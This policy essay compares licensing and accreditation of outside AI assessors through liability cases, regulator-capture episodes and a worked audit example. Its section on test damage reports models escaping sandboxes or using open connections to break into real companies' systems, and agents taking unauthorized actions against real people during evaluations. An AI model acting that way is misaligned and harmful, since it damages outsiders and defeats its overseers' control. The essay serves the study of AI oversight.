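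Causation would be harder to prove. The hospital would have to show that a better test would probably have found the weakness, that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and that the criminal could not have used another model. The assessor could also argue that the criminal, not the report, caused the attack. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but it is weaker when the crime is exactly what the defendant had agreed to guard against.

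### Who can sue besides the client

A developer can sue its own assessor, but it has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable unless it has had to compensate victims and wants to recover some of the money. Anyone else who sues must first show that the assessor owed them a duty.

In Ultramares v. Touche, which New York's highest court decided in 1931, an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected its negligence claim because a careless slip could otherwise make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, which might include certifying accounts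 without a genuine belief that they were right.

Many American states now follow a broader rule from section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly gives false information can be liable to a limited group of people whom the professional meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide. The professional need not know these people's names, but they must have relied on the information in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence.

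British law is closer to Ultramares. In Caparo v. Dickman (1990), Caparo had relied on an electrical company's audited accounts when it bought shares in the company and then took it over. The accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company together, not to help anyone decide which shares to buy. Besides foreseeable harm, a duty required a close enough relationship between the auditor and the claimant, and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose one.

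A bank that bought an unsafe model after reading the published summary of an Illinois audit would probably lose a suit against the auditor under Ultramares or Caparo. It would have a better chance under section 552 if the auditor had known that the developer wanted the report to help sell the model to a few banks. Section 552 also makes people with a public duty to provide information liable to the whole class that the duty protects. The bank could try that rule, but Illinois puts the duty to publish on the developer, not the auditor.

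Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In 1969 a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping magazine, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In Perrett v. Collins (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector and a flying association owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in the crash of a home-built airplane they had certified as airworthy, even if the passenger had not read the certificate.

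Someone injured in an attack that a model helped to plan would therefore have a better claim than the bank, but would still have to prove causation. Judges worry less about liability for physical injuries partly because any number of investors can rely on one report, while an airplane crash injures a limited number of people. A pandemic has no such limit, so a judge might share Cardozo's fear about holding an evaluator liable for one.

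### Who would pay

Under either model, a claimant could usually sue both the individual and the firm. Employees are liable for their own negligence, and employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs. Claimants mostly pursue the employer because it has more money.

However, a license can increase an assessor's personal risk. In 2010 a Florida appeals court held a licensed geologist personally liable for about $4 million over a failed water-treatment project at a country club, even though his firm's contract limited what the club could recover. Florida's legislature later let design firms protect individual employees by contract, under certain conditions. A licensing law for AI assessors should specify when they are personally liable, since some evaluators would not sign a report if it put their homes at risk.

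In a traditional partnership, every partner is liable for all the firm's debts, which gives partners a strong reason to watch one another. Most large American accounting firms are now limited liability partnerships. Partners in these firms are still liable for their own negligence, but a colleague's mistake normally puts only the firm's assets at risk.

Insurance adds to what the firm can pay, up to the policy's limit. Professional policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing and cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a small assessor signed a report in 2028 and closed in 2029, a claimant in 2030 might find no insurance unless the assessor had bought an extension to cover later claims.

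These limits weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose an extra test costs $200,000 and would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average it would prevent $50 million of harm, so it is well worth doing. But the assessor saves only the money it would otherwise have paid out. The figures in this table are invented and assume that victims always win in court.

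| Who pays | Most they could pay | Share of a $100 billion loss | Average saving from the extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual assessor | $1 million | 0.001% | $500 |
| Small firm, from its own assets | $10 million | 0.01% | $5,000 |
| Small firm's insurer | $40 million | 0.04% | $20,000 |
| Large partnership and its insurers | $5 billion | 5% | $2.5 million |

Only the large partnership has a financial reason to pay for the test. An assessor would need at least $400 million at stake for the test to pay for itself, and more if victims sometimes lost their cases.

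Liability works better for smaller harms. If the same test cut the chance of a $20 million loss from 5 percent to 2 percent, it would reduce the average loss by $600,000. The small firm and its insurer could cover the whole loss, so they would benefit from the test. An individual practicing alone would save only $30,000 and would still have reason to skip it. This supports accrediting firms, provided the accreditation body requires substantial reserves or insurance.

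No requirement of this kind could cover the worst cases. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. The large partnership in the table could pay about 0.03 percent of $16 trillion.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certification body that PIP had hired to assess it under EU rules.

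One woman argued that TÜV should have made surprise visits and that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine individual devices or read business records, as Langenbucher recounts in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026). The court left it to national law to determine when a body that failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

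Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV, holding that it could rely on the documents PIP supplied. In France, a commercial court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and after a further appeal a Paris court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV's liability to patients depended on which country's courts heard the case, even though it had done the same work under the same EU directive.

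The EU has since required certification bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits. A patient could now cite a missed visit as a breach, whereas the women had to argue about what a careful certifier would have done. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's test records without checking them is in much the same position as TÜV was, and legislators could decide now how far auditors may rely on such records.

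PIP's insurance also left gaps. It covered only women who had their surgery in France, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law against discrimination by nationality did not extend the coverage to women treated elsewhere. A developer that sells one AI model worldwide could leave its victims with similarly uneven protection.

### Arthur Andersen and its successors

Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, had about 85,000 employees worldwide when US prosecutors indicted it in March 2002 over the destruction of documents. Clients soon left. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were wrong.

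Andersen collapsed because of its indictment, not the damages it owed. Enron's investors recovered about $7 billion, nearly all from banks, while Andersen's American firm paid about $72 million. Thousands of Andersen employees who had never worked on Enron's accounts lost their jobs. Punishing only the people responsible would have spared these employees but done little for investors.

Prosecutors treated the next large firm, KPMG, more leniently. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes, and the Department of Justice agreed to drop its criminal charge if the firm paid $456 million and met other conditions. The attorney general said convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Prosecutors also charged former KPMG employees, but a judge dismissed most of those cases because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying the defendants'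 lawyers.

Legislators have also been cautious about exposing auditors to lawsuits. Langenbucher points out that neither the United States after Enron nor Germany after Wirecard made auditors strictly liable to investors. Germany raised the limit on what a negligent auditor owes the company it audited, to €16 million for listed companies, and removed the limit for gross negligence. But it gave investors no new right to sue.

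### Why strict liability may not suit AI

Strict liability would make an assessor pay for a wrong assessment even if it had worked carefully. Some legal scholars have proposed versions of this for financial auditors and credit rating agencies, usually with caps on liability. Courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Investors would have more reason to sue than a client who had benefited from a lenient report.

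Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, argues that the case for holding financial auditors liable does not transfer well to AI assessors. Financial auditors apply rules familiar to them and their clients, while AI assessors still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. AI assessors often have to predict how a system will behave, so even careful ones will sometimes be wrong. They also tend to see only part of the data and the model, so someone else could often prevent the harm more cheaply. Customers may still treat a certificate on one narrow question as approval of the whole product. Under strict liability, assessors might protect themselves by recommending needless precautions, and insurance would be expensive because the outcomes of lawsuits would be unpredictable.

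The point about access is persuasive, since it would be unfair to make an evaluator pay for a danger that the developer hid. Unsettled standards are a weaker reason to reject strict liability, because they also make negligence hard to judge. A court would still have to decide whether the assessment was wrong. If an evaluator puts the chance of serious misuse at 2 percent and serious misuse then occurs, the estimate may still have been correct.

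Langenbucher would rely more on accreditation, rules on independence and public descriptions of testing methods. The developer would also have a body similar to an audit committee to work with the assessor. These measures could prevent some bad assessments, but official designation alone is not enough, since TÜV was a designated body when it certified PIP.

### Caps, safe harbors and compulsory insurance

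The threat of lawsuits could leave the riskiest models without an assessor. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), which discusses hiring software in Japan, predicted that auditors would refuse work if the fees did not match the liability. Brundage and colleagues share this concern about frontier AI. Auditors typically have much less money than developers, so they may sensibly turn down the systems that most need checking. They may also fear that a developer will sue them over an honest report that hurts its sales or share price.

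Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a "safe harbor" for assessors who act in good faith, follow established practices and handle sensitive information properly. It would protect them from some lawsuits and from having a developer suspend their accounts for legitimate testing. The case for protecting assessors from developers is strong, because the threat of a lawsuit discourages the findings the public most needs. Protecting them from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify, unless victims can still recover their losses from the developer.

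Some proposals would shield the developer instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers certified by an approved private body from claims over customers' misuse of their models. According to Weil, an earlier version of California's SB 813 also included a liability shield. Under Connecticut's pilot program, certification helps in court but does not block claims entirely. If a law fully shielded the developer and capped the assessor's liability at $5 million, victims of a $100 million cyberattack could recover at most 5 percent of their losses. Brundage and colleagues warn against this kind of "liability gap".

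A cap on the assessor's liability does less harm if the developer remains fully liable. An assessor with $50 million in assets and insurance could never pay a $100 billion judgment, so a $50 million cap would cost the victims almost nothing, and it might make insurance easier to buy. A much lower cap would weaken the assessor's incentive to prevent ordinary harms. Legislators could also remove the cap for gross negligence, as Germany has, and for reports the assessor knew to be false.

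Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that some money was available to pay claims. The EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems to have liability insurance. Langenbucher says the Act leaves unclear whether the policy must cover injured outsiders, and thinks it more likely protects only the developer that hired the body. A law meant to help victims should expressly require the policy to cover them.

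Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would put the main insurance requirement on developers. An insurer that had to pay for a developer's accidents would want an accurate assessment and could hire the evaluator itself. The developer could then no longer shop for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator would answer to a company that lost money when the evaluator was wrong. Weil notes that fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years for this reason. A developer's insurer could still require a license or accreditation, but it would have its own reasons to check the evaluator's competence.

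This approach works only for losses an insurer can pay. Weil accepts that, in an extreme catastrophe, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and would add public oversight and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. For larger losses, Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators must under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers may also be unwilling to take part. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun excluding harm from AI from their policies, and think insurance is better suited to the everyday use of AI than to the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

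### When the test does the damage

An assessment can also do harm before anyone writes a report. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The owners of those systems had not hired an assessor or relied on a report, so their complaint would be about how the test was run, and they would first have to establish who ran it.

Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, had set up most of these tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Irregular provided the test environment and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the model it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*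 (2026) states that the same partner had built all four evaluations. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's models got out, and Fortune (2026) reports that it ran the one involving Meta's.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached outside systems while Irregular was testing them. In the Hugging Face break-in that METR investigated, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, whereas in Anthropic's incidents the models used a connection that people had left open.

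Irregular told Semafor that its incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That would not help it much in a negligence case, because a court would more readily find it careless to leave a connection open than to fail to foresee a clever escape. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests more closely, so a court could hold both responsible. Their contract might determine how they shared the cost, but it could not take away an outsider's right to sue.

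Victims might not know they have a claim. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein pointed out that the parties that caused the incidents held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else prompted them to. Google learned in late July about incidents from May and did not think it had to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Even victims who find out may have trouble recovering purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, because many courts limit negligence claims for such losses.

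Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a similar problem in July while running its own test, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

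Accreditation suits the problem of damage from the test itself better than licensing, because an inspector can check a firm's test network, its monitoring and its plan for notifying victims. A licensing rule could still require a named person to confirm before each test that the network is closed. Under either system, the assessor's insurance should explicitly cover such damage, since a policy written for mistakes in reports might not. Regulators would find it hard to suspend a firm like Irregular, though, because it has worked for at least four of the leading developers.

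## Capture of the body that grants the license or accreditation

An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. Practitioners may run a licensing board and keep competitors out. A few audit firms may become too important for their overseer to punish severely. A regulator that is afraid to suspend a firm because several developers rely on it, for example, has begun to protect the firm instead of the public. Frontier developers may also fund or train the people who set standards for assessors, or offer them jobs.

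Licensing mainly increases the risk that practitioners will keep competitors out, because a board needs experts to write and mark its exams, and most of those experts hold the license. Accreditation mainly increases the risk that a few firms become indispensable, since large firms can more easily afford the security and insurance it requires. Developers can influence either kind of body.

### What it costs to restrict entry

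Licensing reduces the number of people who can do a job, which tends to raise their pay and the prices they charge. It may also improve the work, so that customers are willing to pay more for it. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) weighed these effects for American occupations that only some states license. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. On average, it lowered an occupation's surplus, roughly the net benefit to workers and customers, by 12 percent.

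Workers bore 70 percent of this loss and customers 30 percent. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but only enough to offset 80 percent of the rise in prices. Higher wages made up for only 60 percent of what it cost workers to get the license. Existing practitioners can still use licensing to enrich themselves despite these losses, because new licensing laws often exempt them from some of the requirements, so they get the higher pay at little cost. Many of today's AI evaluators would be in that position, and they would also be the obvious candidates for the first licensing board.

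Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge in the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* that their analysis reveals little about medicine and law, because every state licenses them. It may not reveal much about frontier assessment either, because it measures improvements in a service by what customers will pay for them, and most of the benefit of a good frontier assessment would go to people who never buy one. The findings are a better argument for keeping a license cheap and quick to obtain than for rejecting licensing altogether.

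### North Carolina's dentists

A board run by practitioners can also expand the work it controls. State law required six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board to be practicing dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. A dental hygienist held another seat, and the governor appointed one consumer representative. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 non-dentists were doing it at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

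According to the court opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the board responded by putting a dentist in charge of an investigation in which neither the hygienist nor the consumer representative took part. State law did not say that whitening teeth was dentistry, but starting in 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters to whitening businesses and manufacturers. Many of the letters ordered the recipient to stop and warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also advised shopping malls to consider expelling the businesses. The dentists' competitors stopped offering whitening. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from the service.

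The Federal Trade Commission decided that North Carolina's dental board had broken competition law. The board claimed immunity as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this defense by six votes to three. It held that when people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A state supervisor who is not active in the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that an industry can capture a regulator in many other ways.

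The ruling still allows practitioners to run a board. A board of AI evaluators could copy the dentists by announcing that anyone who publishes a test of a model is practicing assessment. University researchers who test public models for free might then stop, even if the board's legal position were weak. Legislators could make this harder by reserving one narrow task for license holders, such as signing the audit that Illinois requires, and keeping for themselves the power to expand what is reserved.

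### KPMG and the leaked inspection plans

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit nearly all the companies in the S&P 500 index. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected. KPMG then recruited a PCAOB supervisor. According to *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the supervisor downloaded confidential inspection material before leaving. The SEC alleged that a PCAOB inspector kept supplying information to KPMG until she joined the firm too, and that a third official leaked more while looking for a job there. Accounting Today's *SEC charges former KPMG and PCAOB officials with ‘stealing’ inspection exam* reports an allegation by the SEC's enforcement co-director that KPMG had hired former PCAOB staff as part of a strategy to improve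 its inspection results.

KPMG learned from the leaks which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. Senior staff then had the papers for some of those audits revised after the firm had issued its reports. KPMG admitted these facts in 2019 and paid $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on training exams, some of which the SEC had required after earlier audit failures. KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, but it continued to audit public companies.

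It is hard to prove that KPMG was too important to suspend. A large company that loses its auditor has three others to choose from, and independence rules may exclude one or two of them because they sell the company other services. When the SEC announced the first charges, it promised to work with companies to minimize side effects on them and their shareholders. That was a reasonable concern, but a small audit firm's clients could have moved elsewhere more easily. However, the PCAOB's record $25 million fine on KPMG's Dutch firm shows that a large firm can still be punished. KPMG also probably would not have gone to so much trouble over inspections it could safely ignore.

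The criminal cases failed after an appeals court ruled in 2022 that confidential regulatory information was not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge vacated the former inspector's convictions after she had served eight months in prison, and that others' convictions or indictments were thrown out too. The PCAOB did fine KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved (PCAOB, 2022). A law creating an AI overseer could avoid this problem by making it a crime to leak inspection plans, whether or not they count as property.

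An overseer of AI auditors might have even more valuable secrets. If it tested applicants on models with hidden flaws, one departing inspector could tell a firm what to look for, and the overseer would have to build new models.

### The PCAOB loses money and people

The PCAOB was set up to resist pressure from audit firms. Public companies and brokerages pay most of its costs, and by law only two of its five board members may be present or former certified public accountants. But the SEC appoints the members, can remove them, and approves the budget, so the board has much less protection from politicians.

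In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The Senate parliamentarian decided that the plan could not use the procedure that avoids the usual 60-vote threshold (Bloomberg Government, *GOP Plan to Ax US Audit Board Fails With Senate Parliamentarian*, 2025), and the board survived. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

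That December the board cut its budget from $399.7 million to $362.1 million for 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). It also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent. The chair had earned $672,676, partly because the board wanted to attract people from well-paid private jobs (CFO Brew, 2026, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*). The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 percent less than in 2025, but the SEC must still approve it.

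The PCAOB has changed its work too. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September, after complaints from audit firms, it removed the outside reviewer from its quality control standard (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). Its strategy through 2030 directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). An AI overseer with a similar priority might not act on a reckless assessment of a dangerous model until somebody misused the model.

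Audit firms gained from some of these decisions, but that does not prove they captured the board. Atkins called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms, in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Voters can also elect a government that wants less regulation. The episode is still a warning for AI oversight, because rules that keep auditors from controlling an AI overseer will not stop a government from weakening it, either on the auditors' behalf or for its own reasons.

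### Who writes the standards for AI assessors

Most people who understand frontier assessment have some stake in how governments regulate it. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts own shares in frontier developers, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. A licensing or accreditation body would have to recruit from the same small pool. Some of its recruits would have learned the work at a developer, and many could probably earn more by joining one.

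The groups now writing standards and guidance have their own interests. The Frontier Model Forum is an organization of AI developers, evaluators wrote AEF-1, and BCS, which leads the British consortium, already keeps a professional register.

International standards have a broader base but are not neutral. National standards bodies nominate the experts who sit on ISO and IEC committees, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favors large companies. Some national bodies also have a financial interest in the result. BSI sells certification under the AI management standard, and its American counterpart, ANSI, owns an accreditation body.

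Even the best-known plan for an independent overseer comes partly from people it would oversee. Nine of the 48 people who wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper listed their employer as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, AIUC or UL Solutions, all of which test AI systems or sell assurance services. The paper discloses these affiliations, and excluding such people would have made it less well informed.

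Bias is more likely to come from how the body defines competence than from an obvious favor. An accounting firm will tend to value quality manuals, and a group that specializes in attacking models will want assessors who are good at attacking them. A developer may think an assessor competent if it finishes on time and asks for little access. All three may be sincere, as were many of the *Going pro?* interviewees who suggested that their own organizations do the certifying. A standards group therefore needs members who would gain nothing from any of these definitions.

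### Designing an overseer that is harder to capture

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the nonprofit could fine auditors itself or refer serious violations to the authorities. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does to compete for scarce experts. To reduce the risk of capture by developers or auditors, its board would have "significant representation from outside both sectors". Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the nonprofit.

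A "significant" share of outsiders on the board should probably mean a majority. North Carolina's single consumer representative could not outvote the other members and had no part in the investigation. The outsiders need not be laypeople, since an epidemiologist or a former aviation regulator could judge whether an assessor's evidence supported its conclusions. But they would still depend on the staff for much of the technical detail. Non-accountants held most of the seats on the PCAOB's board when its staff leaked the inspection plans.

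If several governments appointed the accrediting body's board, no single government could replace it as easily as the SEC replaced the PCAOB's. But the governments might disagree about appointments and leave seats empty. Any of them could also stop recognizing the body's accreditations, which would take away most of its power in that country.

The overseer's funding needs protection from developers as well as governments. If developers paid voluntarily, one that disliked a decision could stop paying. A levy on all frontier developers, set by law for several years at a time, would prevent this and make sudden political cuts harder. Brundage and colleagues want diverse sources of funding, which would also help. High salaries might still expose the overseer to criticism. The PCAOB's salaries helped it recruit but were an easy target for critics.

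Having more than one certifier would stop a single group from controlling who can enter the field. If one turned down a good evaluator for lacking an approved degree, the evaluator could apply to another. But weak applicants would look for the easiest certifier, so a public body would have to set a minimum standard and check that every certifier applied it. There may also be too few assessors to support several certifiers.

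Requiring the overseer to publish its decisions would be cheaper. North Carolina's dentists acted through letters, which avoided the review that an independent state commission would have given a formal rule. An AI licensing board could be required to publish its reasons whenever it rejected an applicant or claimed authority over a new kind of work, along with any financial interests its members had in the outcome. It would keep its inspection plans secret until the inspections were over.

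Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. An overseer could apply the same rule to its own staff. It would have delayed two PCAOB officials' moves to KPMG, but it would not have stopped the third from leaking information while still applying for a job. Staff should therefore have to report job talks immediately, and should then lose access to files about the prospective employer. A long waiting period might also discourage experts from joining the overseer, because developers offer many of the best jobs in their field. Paying former staff for part of that period would help.

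People who come from developers pose a different problem, since they may own shares in a private company that they cannot sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on audits as subcontractors on narrow technical questions but not lead them. An overseer could similarly ask former developer staff how to test a model without giving them a vote on who may assess it.

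## One frontier model assessed under each scheme

Larkfield is an invented company that trains frontier models and earns enough that Illinois requires it to have a yearly audit. It plans to release a new model, Larkfield 3, in eight weeks. Before then, an outside team of ten will test the model for biological, cyber and alignment risks. Some months later, auditors will check whether Larkfield followed its safety plan.

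Under individual licensing, only a licensed assessor may sign a report, but the assessor's employer needs no approval. Under firm accreditation, only an accredited firm may do the work, and inspectors reopen some of its finished reports, but the firm may let any employee sign. A third scheme requires both a licensed signer and an accredited firm. Larkfield chooses and pays its assessors under all three schemes.

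### Scope and access

Larkfield first decides what kind of help it wants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes confirmatory assessments, robustness assessments and "supplementation", in which outsiders lend a developer expertise or extra staff. Larkfield could hire biologists to write questions for its own test and then truthfully tell customers that outside experts took part, although nobody independent had checked the result. A code of conduct or an accreditation standard could require the report to explain what the outsiders did, but neither would stop Larkfield from choosing a narrow scope.

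The outsiders will probably produce only a small part of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68 percent were internal. Much of the team's job is therefore deciding how far to trust Larkfield's own tests.

The team also needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts to the model and read its responses. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it. Evaluators also need enough time for their work and information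 about how the developer built and tested the model.

Outside evaluators often get little time with a model. Apollo Research and AISI, the British government's evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said they now got days instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

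Larkfield offers ten working days of black-box access. A licensed assessor could refuse to sign a report based on so little access, and an accreditation body could forbid firms from accepting such terms. If the law did not require an assessment, though, Larkfield could go without one.

Some developers allow far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements because a test of the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise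 while the developer is using the model internally.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But he fears that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticize them. A licensing board could limit how long one person audited the same developer, even if that person changed auditing firms.

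Deep access makes the assessor a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case. An accreditation inspector might have found the exposed connection beforehand, which a licensing exam could not have done. If Larkfield cites security as its reason for withholding access, the auditing firm can reasonably point to its accreditation in response.

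### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much of an audit readers still have to take on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access and a few internal documents | Differences between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
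| 2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in anything they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

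Larkfield's ten-day test barely reaches level 1. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to level 2, which Brundage and colleagues expected to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 if companies and others invested enough.

The levels also affect the choice between licensing and accreditation. At level 1, Brundage and colleagues would accept a single organization or a small team. From level 2, they want accredited organizations with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, who they suggest should sign it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want something close to a check on both the firm and its lead auditor once auditors see a company's secrets. Still, an accredited firm with a licensed lead could not produce a level 2 audit from ten days of black-box access.

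### Tests run and graded by AI

The team begins with written questions about growing viruses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers such tests in its 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Software, often another language model, grades the answers, and the network recommends comparing the software's grades with human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators should also try different prompts to bring out the tested model's best performance, and record each change.

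The guidance does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, assessments by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much it helps a novice. An assessment of Larkfield 3 would require nearly all of these. Examiners could base fair questions on the guidance, but the questions would test candidates on the easiest part of the job.

For the cyber tests, the team gives the model a simulated network to break into. Many existing tests are now too easy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder one would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost at least $500,000, about as much as a level 1 audit. An accredited firm could spread this cost over several clients, but a licensed assessor working alone probably could not pay it.

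AI agents do most of the remaining work. They write prompts, run the tests and grade 40,000 transcripts. Software can also determine how much testing is enough. A tool released by AISI continues an evaluation while the results are uncertain and stops it when they are precise or stable.

The lead assessor cannot read 40,000 transcripts. Suppose the AI grader flags 200 as dangerous, and people then read 400 of the other 39,800, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. The lead can be about 95 percent confident that the grader was wrong about fewer than 0.75 percent of the unflagged transcripts, but it could still have missed almost 300 dangerous answers. If one kind of dangerous answer appears once in every 1,000 transcripts, there is about a two-in-three chance that the sample of 400 contains none.

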